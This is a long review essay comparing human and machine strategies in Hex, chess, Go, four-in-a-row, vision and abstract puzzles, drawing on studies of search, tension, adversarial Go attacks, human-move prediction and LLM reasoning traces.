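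Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saving copies of each at different stages of training. On the largest board, the programs searched from 1 to 512 positions before each move. A program with ten times as much training could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the computing during play. This trade-off continued until the program searched only one position before each move.

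This surprised Jones, who had expected that gaining strength would take much less computing during play than in training. Jones suggests that search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices across all the positions the network might encounter. The program therefore does a large amount of computing once, in training, and a small amount at every move, in search.

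Whether more training or more search takes less computing overall depends on how often the program will play. Suppose that training a program takes as much computing as a million of its moves. Training it ten times as much would take the equivalent of nine million more moves, and each move would then need a fifteenth as much computing as before. The extra training would reduce the total after about 9.6 million moves. More search would therefore use less computing for a program that will play a few thousand games, while more training would use less for one that millions of people will use.

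Both kinds of computing have diminishing returns. While the Hex programs were still improving, one with twice as much training compute as its opponent won about two thirds of their games. Jones points out that if two players draw random numbers and the highest number wins, a player who draws twice as many as the other also wins two thirds of the time. Perhaps a Hex program has a number of strategies proportional to its computing, and the program with the best strategy wins, but Jones allows that the similarity may be a coincidence.

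Computing for training can also go into a larger network or into training a smaller one for longer. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros studied AlphaZero programs for two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. They found that a large network makes better use of a given amount of computing, even if training ends long before the network stops improving. If the same holds in Go, chess and shogi, AlphaZero's networks could have been up to a hundred times larger for the same amount of computing. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) adds that researchers can use these regularities to work out in advance the best network size for a given amount of computing.

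But a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position. Neumann and Gros note that a smaller one may therefore be better when time for a move is limited. Both sizes can work in chess, where Stockfish uses a small network and Leela a large one.

Jones's exchange rate comes from one game, on boards small enough for the best programs to play almost perfectly, so it may be different in chess. The poor results in Fischer random chess also suggest that some search is worth keeping, even where training takes less computing.

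### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, was interested in a similar trade-off between memory and calculation. One of his examples was the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. In *Human Window on the World*, Michie (1985) recalls a 1977 meeting in Toronto where Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a table giving the right move for each of the ending's about four million positions.

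The side with the queen can nearly always win, and masters usually do against human opponents. In Toronto, two international masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly tried and failed to beat Thompson's program. They wanted to know the main ideas behind its defence, but Thompson could not tell them, and they could not learn them from the program either, because its table contained only positions and moves.

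*From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, describes four ways to program this ending. The table below orders them from the most memory used to the most calculation.

| Program | What it stores | What it calculates | Could a person understand it? | Could a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete table | A move for each of four million positions | Almost nothing | No | Yes, by looking up each position |
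| Rules for moves | Which move suits each type of position | The type of position | Yes, if the types make sense to people | Yes |
| Rules for subgoals | Which subgoal suits each type of position | A short search for a way to reach it | Yes | Yes |
| Complete search | The rules of chess | Every line to the end of the game | Yes | No |

In chess, a subgoal might be to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. Several short searches, one for each subgoal, need far less calculation than a single search to checkmate, because the number of possible move sequences grows so quickly with depth.

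Michie's *human window* is the part of this range where a person could both understand a program and carry it out. A complete table lies outside it because a bare list of moves gives no reasons, and so does complete search, because people cannot keep more than a few layers of moves and replies in mind. Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, held that the best balance between memory and calculation depends on "the relative costs of these two commodities".

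Van Emden and Vellino argue that if memory and calculation are both scarce, the most efficient program will lie somewhere between complete search and a complete table. A program that relies on complete search can avoid a lot of calculation by storing a few results, but each further result saves less. Similarly, the first steps in compressing a complete table save a lot of memory, and later steps save less. On this argument, concepts such as "drive the king to the edge" may be useful to people because they save both memory and calculation.

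The argument gives little reason to expect machines to use the same concepts as people. As van Emden and Vellino acknowledge, even the cheapest computers can hold the complete table for this ending, so memory limits no longer push a programmer towards a compromise between storing answers and calculating them. They also have no common scale for comparing a brain's memory and speed with a computer's. People and machines may both have to trade memory against speed, but under such different limits that they settle on different strategies.

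Michie thought this could be dangerous outside chess. In the 1970s, the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a computer in charge of a rolling mill and kept human operators to supervise it. The operators couldn't understand what it was doing and wanted to intervene when it was working well. After they learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when it went wrong. Michie concluded that if programmers care only about performance, experts will probably be unable to follow the resulting programs. He wanted programmers to look for programs inside the human window, even where less intelligible ones would perform just as well.

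### Choosing the costs to fit

Explanations based on cost can be too easy to produce, because a theorist can justify almost any behaviour by choosing the right cost. Suppose each extra second of thought helps a player less than the one before. If the player stops after ten seconds, the theorist can make that the optimal time by setting the cost of a second equal to the benefit of the eleventh. A higher cost would make it optimal to stop after two seconds instead.

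In four-in-a-row, players with up to 20 seconds for each move planned further ahead than players with less time but did not play better. The extra planning looks like wasted effort, but a defender of resource-rationality could reply that the players had no better use for the extra seconds. Nobody could refute this without a separate measure of the cost of computing.

Russek and colleagues note that most earlier studies assumed a cost for thinking instead of measuring it. They measured one part of that cost, the time used on the clock. They grouped positions by how good they were and how much time the player had left, then recorded how often players in each group went on to win. They included only positions in which the opponent had plenty of time. The cost of spending 20 seconds is the difference in winning chances between otherwise similar positions in which the player's remaining time differs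 by 20 seconds.

This cost rose faster than the time spent, and depended on how much time was left. The researchers give a simple formula with both properties. If T is the time left and a and b are constants, with b greater than 1, the cost of thinking for t seconds is a(t/T)^b. The longest worthwhile time to think is then

t = T × (benefit / a)^(1/b).

If b is 2, a player should think twice as long for four times the benefit. Under the formula, a player should also think longer when more time is left. The best policy calculated from the measured costs instead of the formula had the same two features. So did the players' thinking times, which rose with the benefit but levelled off, and were longer in slower games.

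This is a real test because the costs came from who won, not from how long anyone thought about a move, so a theorist could not have adjusted them to make the players look sensible. But this only partly answers the objection. To predict average thinking times, the researchers also had to assume how long a useful computation takes a person. They took the time Stockfish needed to find the best move and multiplied it by 20,000, a number they were free to choose. Thinking is also tiring as well as time-consuming, so a theorist can still explain a hasty move by saying that the effort was not worth it.

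Hick's law could also explain the levelling off. According to this law, response time in many simple tasks rises with the logarithm of the number of options. Positions in which thinking is more beneficial may also offer more serious options, so the curve could level off even if players ignored the clock. Hick's law does not explain why they thought longer in slower games, which gives some advantage to the explanation based on the cost of computing.

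Players also departed from the best policy in two ways. Under that policy, they would move faster as the clock runs down, but they were slowest in the middle of the game and faster at the beginning and the end. They would also think for as long in a ten-minute game as in a three-minute one when the position, the benefit and the time left are the same, but their thinking times differed. Russek and colleagues suggest that players know their openings in advance, which would explain the fast start, and that they learn a typical thinking time for each kind of game and reuse it. Both ideas are plausible, and reusing a typical time would approximate the best policy with little computation. But the researchers proposed these ideas after seeing the results, so they still need to be tested separately.

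## Do humans and engines play differently, and what do they share?

People take longer than engines to examine each position, so they have more reason to avoid positions that need a lot of calculation. The simplest way to do this in chess is to trade pieces. In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) looked for this tendency in 1,200 games between grandmasters and 1,200 tournament games between Stockfish and Leela.

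Chess players speak of tension when pieces could capture one another but neither side has done so yet. To measure it, the researchers drew a network for every position, with the pieces and the contested empty squares as nodes. A piece has a link to any enemy piece it could capture, any friendly piece whose capturer it could take, and any empty square where it could capture an enemy piece that moved there. The tension is the network's largest eigenvalue, which is roughly the factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each extra step.

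If every link has the same weight, six links that connect twelve pieces in separate pairs give a tension of 1, while six links that connect four pieces, each to the other three, give a tension of 3. The measure therefore depends on how interconnected the threats are, as well as on how many there are. Tension reached about 10.4 in an unrealistic game in which both sides always chose the move that raised it most.

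In both sets of games, tension rose for about 30 plies as the two sides came into contact, stayed high until about ply 60, and then fell as pieces left the board. The peak was higher in the human games. Cerioli and colleagues attribute this to opening theory, since grandmasters follow well-known lines until about ply 40, and many of these lead to crowded positions full of direct threats. Once the grandmasters had to calculate for themselves, they exchanged pieces and the tension dropped quickly. The engines kept more pieces on the board and left threats unresolved for much longer.

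Some exchanges happen because a player is already winning and wants to give the opponent fewer chances. In both sets, decisive games began to diverge from draws before tension peaked, which suggests that players more often exchange pieces because they have an advantage than to get one. But an existing advantage can't fully explain the exchanges, because in the human games tension fell fastest in draws.

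### Strategy or strength?

The engines in this comparison are also much stronger than the grandmasters, and strength alone might account for the difference. To check, the researchers added up the tension over the first 150 plies of games between Lichess players rated from 1000 to 2700. The total rose roughly linearly with rating. It was slightly higher in rapid than in blitz games, and higher again in grandmasters' classical games, where players have the most time. When Stockfish played itself at fixed search depths, deeper searches also produced more tension.

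These results make the engines seem less different from people. Stronger players, and players with more time, keep more tension than others, and engines may continue the same trend. A player who can calculate the consequences of an entangled position has less need to escape from it. On this account, both people and engines keep more tension when they can calculate more.

Other explanations could also fit the data. Grandmasters choose their own openings, whereas the championship engines start from unbalanced ones. Engine games also last longer, which may raise a total counted up to ply 150. Stockfish's games against itself avoid the first problem because each began with 12 plies from a human game. But they cover only one engine, and search depth can't be converted exactly to a human rating. Separating style from strength would require grandmasters and engines of equal strength to play from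 the same openings.

### Beyond the horizon

A player's mistakes can reveal more about its method than its average performance does. Suppose a program that searches ten plies ahead finds that it will lose a trapped bishop on the tenth, but that giving up a pawn would delay the capture until ply 12. Ply 12 is beyond its search depth, so it counts only the pawn as lost. The program gives up the pawn, and may repeat the mistake until it has lost several pawns and the bishop as well. This is called the *horizon effect*. People make short-sighted moves too, but someone who understands that the bishop has no escape knows it is lost, however many plies away the capture is.

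In the 1990s and early 2000s, people tried to exploit this weakness. They chose slow plans whose benefits would appear only beyond the program's search depth. They also kept the tension by avoiding exchanges, because with fewer pieces there are fewer moves to consider and the program can search further ahead.

Playing unusual openings against engines did not always work. In one game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, Kasparov chose the rare Mieses Opening to take the program out of its opening book. He tried similar openings in other games, but they also took him away from his own style. The world champion Vladimir Kramnik could still draw an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002. Since then, deeper search and trained evaluation functions have made such tactics much less useful.

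Programs that use Monte Carlo tree search can miss a trap that depends on one unlikely reply, because they concentrate their search on moves that look promising. Lee Sedol won only one game against AlphaGo, and he did it with a move that, according to DeepMind, the program had given about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played.

A *fortress* defeats search in another way. Suppose White has a king, a bishop that moves on the dark squares, and a pawn on the a-file. Black has only a king, on a8, the corner where the pawn would promote. Because a8 is a light square, the bishop can never attack it, and White can never drive the king away. The game is a draw, although Shannon's evaluation function would put White about four pawns ahead.

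Searching deeper barely helps an engine, because White will still be about four pawns ahead after 10, 20 or 50 plies. A person can tell the result from the colour of the corner, without calculating any moves. Tablebases now give engines the answer to this ending, but they don't cover fortresses with many pieces. In a three-minute game in 2008, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura locked the pawns against the engine Rybka, which was ahead in material. Rybka opened the position to avoid a draw under the 50-move rule, and lost.

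### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Neural networks have introduced stranger failures. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that Wang and colleagues trained only to beat KataGo. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program builds a group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo defends the ring too late and loses so many stones that it loses the game.

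KataGo plays better than any person when it runs 4,096 simulations for each move. The attacking program still won 97.3 per cent of games against it at that setting, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, and could win even when KataGo ran 10 million simulations. Yet people have little trouble with the positions that defeat KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to beat several other superhuman programs, so the weakness was not limited to one network.

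Extra search probably helped so little because the network that misjudges the position also guides the search. If its policy gives a low probability to the moves that threaten the ring, and its value output rates the ring as safe, most simulations will explore other moves.

KataGo's developer added positions from these attacks to its training. The researchers then trained new attackers against the improved networks. The later results in this table come from *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024).

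| KataGo network | Attack | Simulations for each move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023 | Original ring attack | None | About 6% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger group | 65,536 | 56% |

The training protected KataGo against the attack it was designed for, but not against variations of that attack. KataGo had apparently learned to handle certain rings without learning the general principle that a ring can be captured like any other group.

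The researchers also repeated the cycle themselves, training an attacker, then a defender against it, then another attacker. *Iterated adversarial training* reports that one new attack won 81 per cent of games when the defender ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4 per cent when it ran 4,096. More search can therefore make up for some of these weaknesses. But another variation won about 90 per cent of games, and training it took roughly a quarter of the computing used to train the defended program.

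One possible explanation for the weakness was that KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. To test this, the researchers trained a Go program with a transformer instead, but a new attacker beat that too. *Beyond the Board* reports that attackers overcame every defence the team tested, though finding a successful attack took more computing than before.

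These failures are strong evidence that KataGo does not judge the safety of groups as people do, but people could still have comparable blind spots. One of the attacking programs trained for 545 million steps, and nobody could train an opponent against a grandmaster for that many. Firestone's demand for fair comparisons applies here because we know far more about the worst positions for KataGo than about those for a person.

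### How often do engines choose human moves?

Attacks like these look for rare positions, but researchers can also measure how often an engine would have played the move a person chose in an ordinary game. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested this in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, using Lichess games between players rated 1100 to 1999. They took 10,000 games from each band of 100 rating points and left out the first ten plies and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

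"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior: Chess as a Model System" compares Stockfish and Leela with Maia, a family of networks trained to predict human moves. Each Maia network is the same type as AlphaZero's, but it learned from 12 million human games in one rating band instead of from self-play, and it chooses moves without search. The table shows how often each program matched human moves in the rating band where it did best.

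| Program | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 1 ply | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, searching 5 plies | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, searching 15 plies | 41.1% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100–1199 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900–1999 | 52.9% |

A match of 41 per cent is closer to the achievable maximum than it sounds. *Maia-2* (2024) points out that no program could come close to 100 per cent, because even one person will not always choose the same move in the same position. Many positions also offer several good moves.

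Chess sites commonly create easier computer opponents by limiting how far they search. Yet the deepest version of Stockfish tested was the best or nearly the best version at predicting the moves of players at almost every rating. If weaker players were like engines with less search, a shallower version should have predicted their moves best. A weakened engine can therefore lose as often as an amateur while choosing different moves. Each version of Maia, by contrast, was best at predicting the moves of players near the ratings it had learned from.

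The engines also disagreed with each other. The strongest Leela chose the same move as the deepest Stockfish in only 47 per cent of positions, about as often as it matched people. It agreed with the Maia trained on 1900-rated players 63 per cent of the time. Dividing chess players into humans and machines would therefore be misleading.

*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared the kinds of move that Maia and Leela recommended in the same games. Maia recommended captures and checks more often than Leela did, a bias that chess writers have commonly noticed in people. Humans in the tension study were similarly ready to exchange pieces, although that study's main comparison used grandmasters and Maia learned mostly from amateurs.

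Giving Maia a small tree search made its predictions of human moves worse by 5 to 10 percentage points. This is consistent with the evidence that people look ahead, because AlphaZero's search is designed to find better moves and may correct the errors that Maia should reproduce. Maia was also trained on human moves, so it has already learned from whatever look-ahead those people did, much as a network can learn from Stockfish's searches. Allie, another model of human play, improved very slightly with a search designed to imitate people, from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent.

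The latest version, Maia-3, matches 57.1 per cent of human moves on a standard set of blitz games, compared with 52.0 per cent for Maia-2. Monroe and colleagues used the same network design for Maia-3 and for a new version of Leela, which gained more than 100 Elo points. Similar networks can therefore learn to play like an amateur or better than any person, depending on their training data.

### What the clock adds

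The Maia models do not use the time left on the clock, and their developers leave out positions where a player is in serious time trouble. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two nearly identical networks. Only one received the time control, both players' remaining time and the time spent on recent moves. They tested both networks on almost 1.5 million positions from May 2026.

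Adding clock information raised the overall match with human moves from 55.46 to 56.19 per cent. The gain grew as time ran short, reaching 2.45 points when players had less than 5 per cent of their starting time left. At that stage, it was larger for players rated above 2100 than for those below 1500. Dziwniel and Lu suggest that stronger players respond to the clock more systematically, which would make their moves easier to predict.

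The two networks differed more clearly in the size of their mistakes. People's moves were on average 0.60 pawns worse than Stockfish's choice when they had plenty of time, and 1.36 pawns worse in severe time trouble. The network that was given the clock time reproduced this decline almost exactly. The other network played slightly worse than people who had plenty of time and better than people who were short of it, presumably because it had learned an average of the two.

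Positions in time trouble may also be harder than others, so the researchers changed the clock times given to the network and kept the positions the same. People blundered on 11.6 per cent of moves in severe time trouble. In the same positions, the network blundered on 11.4 per cent of moves when given the real clock times, but on only 9.0 per cent when given clock times that showed plenty of time left. The clock therefore affected the network's play directly, not just through the kinds of position that arise late in a game.

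A larger version matched human moves 4.92 percentage points more often than Maia-3 in severe time trouble, though Maia-3 had never trained on such positions. The advantage was only 0.42 points under Maia-3's own test conditions. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) reports that clock information improved move-matching by 2.38 points in rapid games. Its model matched only about 53 per cent of moves without the clock, which may have left more room for improvement.

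These models describe which moves people make under time pressure, but not how they choose them. Unlike a depth-limited engine, the models reflect that people's errors depend on how much time they have left to think, so a person does not have one fixed level of skill that determines a move for every position.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Maia-3 has internal features that respond to familiar tactics such as forks, where one piece attacks two others at once. This is not very surprising, because Maia-3 learned from human games. AlphaZero learned without them, so any human concept inside it must have come from the game itself.

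In a 2022 study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including Kramnik, trained simple probes to predict human chess concepts from the activations of AlphaZero's network. Many of the concepts, such as material and king safety, came from Stockfish's handwritten evaluation function. The probes could recover many of the concepts tested, and the researchers could see when each one appeared by testing copies of the network saved during training.

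AlphaZero had therefore learned to represent some of the same things that people notice, though it may not use them as a person would. The game itself may also explain the overlap. A player with an extra queen usually wins, so any network that predicts results well will need to represent material in some form.

The openings they played over time suggest that people and AlphaZero acquired this knowledge differently. Human players began with a narrow range of first moves, mostly advancing the king's pawn two squares, and tried more alternatives over the centuries. AlphaZero started by trying every first move and narrowed its choices as it trained.

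In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Lisa Schut and colleagues asked whether people could also learn something new from AlphaZero. They looked for patterns in the network's activations that distinguished the lines its search preferred from the ones it rejected. They kept those that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that another network could learn from examples.

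Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's choices in them, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better the second time. Because the study had only four participants and no comparison group, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice or from easier positions. But the results suggest that at least some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas lie inside Michie's human window, unlike Thompson's endgame table. Well-chosen examples and AlphaZero's ability to generalise may explain this difference.

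### Professional Go since 1980

Professional Go players have been learning from programs on a much larger scale. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, examined how professional play changed between 1980 and 2026, using about 150 games from each four-year period.

Go stones don't move, so the researchers needed a new measure of tension. They used KataGo to estimate which player would end up controlling each point on the board. They added a stone at random and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. Tension is high when the fates of many groups and areas depend on one another, so one move can affect several fights at once.

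Tension in professional games was fairly steady until 2007, began to rise around 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019, just after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It has since stayed above its earlier level. Games after 2016 come close to those of Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo's successors, running 200 simulations per move.

General improvement does not seem to explain the rise. Among amateurs, tension falls as players improve, the reverse of the pattern in chess. Beginners fight in close contact and leave many weak groups, and their games have even more tension than random play. The two measures of tension are too different to compare directly, but the contrast shows that stronger play does not mean more tension in every type of game.

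The case that professionals learned this style from machines is weaker than the study's title suggests. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo's victory, when the best programs were no stronger than good amateurs and professionals had little to learn from them. The measure also depends on how KataGo evaluates the board. The researchers checked it against Leela Zero, but the two programs learned in similar ways and might share biases.

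The convergence is only partial, because other habits have not moved in the same direction. A mixed group of tournament programs tended to play far from the previous move and away from enemy stones. Professionals after 2016 played slightly closer to the previous move than their predecessors did, and more often in contact with enemy stones. When the researchers plotted the distance between moves against the number of captured stones, professionals had moved closer to the engines mainly because they captured more. The sharp rise just after 2016 fits the idea that players learned from AI, and other researchers have found that professional openings changed fastest at about the same time.

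Professionals also found the new positions harder to handle than engines did. In games that were still balanced, human error rates rose through the late middlegame as unresolved fights accumulated, while the tournament programs' error rates stayed low. Professionals seem to have adopted a style that suits a player with far more computing power, and they make more mistakes as a result.

This is a reason to distinguish learning a machine's conclusions from learning how it reaches them. Suppose the Nim searcher notices that whenever two piles remain, the arithmetician makes them equal. He can win with this rule without learning any binary arithmetic. Similarly, a professional can learn from KataGo that an early invasion is sound without running thousands of simulations or evaluating the board as KataGo's network does.

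Transfer shows that a machine's knowledge can take a form that people can use, which was not certain beforehand. It may even change a person's own strategy by giving them new patterns to recognise and new moves to consider. But researchers would need evidence about the steps between seeing a position and choosing a move to show that people and machines have come to share a method. For example, they could test whether grandmasters who learn one of AlphaZero's concepts also begin to misjudge the positions in which that concept misleads AlphaZero.

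## Do language and vision models solve problems as people do?

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers something like the commentaries that de Groot collected from chess players. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, used this reasoning to study how models plan in four-in-a-row, the game in which van Opheusden and colleagues had measured people's look-ahead. A model is less likely to have memorised good moves in this game than in chess, which is much more common online.

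### Looking ahead on paper

The researchers held a tournament in which every pair of 27 models played four games. Nearly all the models date from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, so newer ones may plan differently. For 13 of the 27 models, the companies provide only summaries of the reasoning, so the researchers analyzed the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete records of reasoning, or traces.

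GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves considered in it. For example, if a trace contained one move with two possible replies and then a second move with no replies, the tree would have two branches, and the first would split in two. A person also converted 140 of the traces. GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth as the person's in 98.6 per cent of these cases and were identical in 75 per cent.

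The deepest line in a trace was 1.8 plies long on average, and the averages for individual models ranged from 1.0 to 3.5. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated a depth of four to six moves for people, but they used a fitted model, so the two figures are hard to compare. A language model might also compute something about later moves without writing it down.

Models that wrote larger trees won more games. The same was true of a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, when only its room to reason was increased. The benefit seemed to come from considering more first moves. Depth did not predict how often a model won once the number of first moves was taken into account. But there were only 14 models, and those that considered more first moves also tended to look further ahead, so the two effects are hard to separate.

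Chen and colleagues then asked which parts of the tree determined the choice of move. Suppose a trace considers moves A and B. A leads to a position that scores 5, but the trace also mentions a reply that lowers the score to 1. B scores 4 at first and 3 after the reply. A player who uses the whole tree will choose B, while one who ignores the replies will choose A. The researchers scored positions by counting patterns, much as the model of human play does, and tested both rules. They also tested a mixture of the two:

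value = (1 − γ) × score after the move + γ × value after the best reply.

If γ is 0.5, A is worth 3 and B is worth 3.5, so the replies still make B the better choice. If γ is 0.1, A is worth 4.6 and B is worth 3.9.

For each of the thirteen models with enough data for this test, the rule that ignored replies predicted moves better than the rule that used the whole tree, and the best value of γ was close to zero. Only the rule that ignored replies was right on 1,236 turns, and only the whole-tree rule was right on 512. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a tree search predicted people's moves better.

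The score for a position includes the opponent's threats, which reduces the risk of ignoring the opponent's replies. If the opponent has three in a row, the position scores badly even before anyone considers the next move. Models that gave the opponent's threats more weight won more often.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

These results depend on how the researchers scored positions, so they also ran an experiment without scores. They deleted some of the paragraphs from three models' traces and had each model choose a move again from the shortened trace. The table gives the range across the three models.

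| What the researchers deleted | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| The same, but keeping the first step of that analysis | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, but keeping the deeper steps as well | 2.1–3.7% |
| The final decision and the longest analysis of another move | 0.0–1.2% |

Deleting the analysis of the chosen move often changed the choice, so the models do use what they write. But restoring the first step of that analysis was almost enough to bring the original move back, and restoring the deeper steps added very little.

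The experiment may underestimate the effect of the deeper steps. A sentence such as "this move looks strong" mentions only the first move, so it could count as shallow even if it sums up a long analysis. One test would be to change the outcome of a deep line, instead of deleting the line, and see whether the model changes its move.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might write out long sequences of moves and then ignore them. Transformers may be poor at carrying a value back through a tree whose parts are scattered over a long text. Or a model's predictions of the board may become less reliable with each move, which would make it sensible to ignore the later predictions. Collins and colleagues found that people also look only a few moves ahead in new games. This saves people effort, but a language model doesn't save effort by ignoring moves it has already written out.

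If newer models played chess better, that would not show that they had begun to look many moves ahead. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) reviews 84 recent studies of chess involving people, engines and language models. Ciancarini and Pareschi did not accept strong moves alone as evidence of planning, and they found that relatively little of the research had examined planning directly.

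### Comparing mistakes

Most vision models leave no written reasoning, so researchers often compare their mistakes with people's. The usual measure is *error consistency*, which applies a statistic called Cohen's kappa, or κ, to right and wrong answers. Two systems agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. Accurate systems will often agree in this sense by chance, so the measure corrects for that:

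κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose a person and a model each identify 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, we expect both to be right on 64 pictures and both to be wrong on 4, so their expected agreement is 0.68. The table shows how κ depends on the number of pictures that both get wrong.

| Pictures both get wrong | Pictures both get right | Observed agreement | κ |
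|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 72 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

The person and the model have the same accuracy in every row, but exactly the same pictures are difficult for both only in the first row.

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, used error consistency to compare 45 vision models with ten people who had named objects from filled-in silhouettes. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people. Only four of those 34 were as consistent with people as people were with one another, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score. The other 30 had a median score of 78 per cent of the human level.

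Training seems to matter here, as well as accuracy. CLIP and SigLIP both learned by matching pictures with text. CLIP was about as accurate as people and shared nearly as many of their mistakes as another person would. SigLIP was more accurate than people but shared few of their mistakes.

These scores are uncertain for individual models, because the test used only 80 silhouettes and an accurate model makes few mistakes to compare. A model's resemblance to people on this test was also a poor predictor of its resemblance on other tasks, such as choosing the odd one out from three colours or three objects. Even a high κ is only indirect evidence of a shared strategy, since some silhouettes may be ambiguous enough to mislead almost any system.

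### The same score on a physics test

*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models on a prediction task. Each viewer sees about 1.5 seconds of a simulated scene, such as a row of dominoes starting to fall, and predicts whether two particular objects will touch. The test has 1,200 videos, each with judgments from about 100 people.

The best model was V-JEPA2, which learned from unlabelled video. The researchers left it unchanged and trained a small network to answer the question from its activations, using about 8,000 other videos. They trained this network eight times from different random starting points. V-JEPA2 averaged 73.2 per cent correct and people averaged 74.2 per cent, but the two did well on different kinds of scene.

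| Type of scene | V-JEPA2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Linked objects | 75.6% | 63.8% |
| Objects in containers | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| Dominoes | 58.2% | 68.7% |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9% | 87.7% |

Individual people's scores on one type of scene typically varied by 5 to 8 points around the average, so a gap of 10 to 12 points would be unusual for a person, though not extraordinary. Results on some of the rolling and sliding videos also depended on how the computer had drawn them, which makes the gap on those videos less reliable than the others.

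Li and colleagues found that the most common answer among the eight versions of V-JEPA2 differed from the majority human answer on 26.4 per cent of the videos. The majority answers of two halves of the human group differed on 4.8 per cent. The corresponding values of κ, 0.48 and 0.91, measure agreement between the answers themselves, whereas error consistency measures agreement in whether each answer was right. On a yes-or-no question, the two measures have the same observed agreement but different agreement expected by chance. We estimate from the average accuracies that error consistency between V-JEPA2 and people is only about 0.32.

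Comparing one half of the human group with the other exaggerates how much individuals agree. Suppose 70 per cent of people expect two objects to touch. Two groups of 50 will almost always have the same majority answer, but two people chosen at random will disagree 42 per cent of the time.

How often one person disagrees with the majority would be more informative, and we can estimate it from the published averages. People were wrong 25.8 per cent of the time. If the majority is right about a video, the people who disagree with it are the ones who are wrong, and if the majority is wrong, those who disagree are outnumbered by those who are wrong. The average person therefore disagreed with the majority on at most 25.8 per cent of videos, and the scores on the hardest videos imply at least 11 per cent. V-JEPA2 disagreed with the majority more often than the average person did, but the difference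 was much smaller than a comparison of 26.4 with 4.8 suggests.

Li and colleagues think people may simulate how a scene will unfold, while the models rely more on visible cues that tend to go with each outcome. In a few videos, the objects were already touching when the clip stopped, so no prediction was needed. V-JEPA2 and people disagreed on 10.5 per cent of these, compared with 26.8 per cent of the rest. Another model, DINOv2, scored 57.5 per cent on dominoes even though it processes each frame separately, so V-JEPA2 seems to have gained little on those scenes from learning about motion.

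This evidence fits the proposed difference but does not establish it. Videos that require a prediction are also harder, so any two systems might disagree on them more often. V-JEPA2 may also contain something like a simulation that the small network on top of it did not learn to use. Researchers would need to look inside the model to find out, as they have done with Leela's network.

### Right answers from unintended rules

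Another way to compare strategies is to ask for the rule behind each answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about ideas such as "inside" and "above". The puzzles are modelled on ARC, a well-known test of abstract reasoning, but are simpler. Each one shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked for both the new grid and the rule.

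In the usual version of the test, a model receives each grid as rows of digits, with a different digit for each colour. OpenAI's o3, at its medium reasoning setting, solved 77.1 per cent of the puzzles in this form, and 75.6 per cent when it could also write and run programs. People, who saw the grids as pictures, solved 73 per cent.

The rules that people and models wrote differ in ways these scores don't show. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects, and a person wrote that rule. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties using the digits that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. Although the digits were arbitrary, this rule worked for all the examples, but it gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the solver had to pick out the middle colour. Claude Sonnet 4 took the second smallest of the values that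 appeared least often, which happened to give the right answer.

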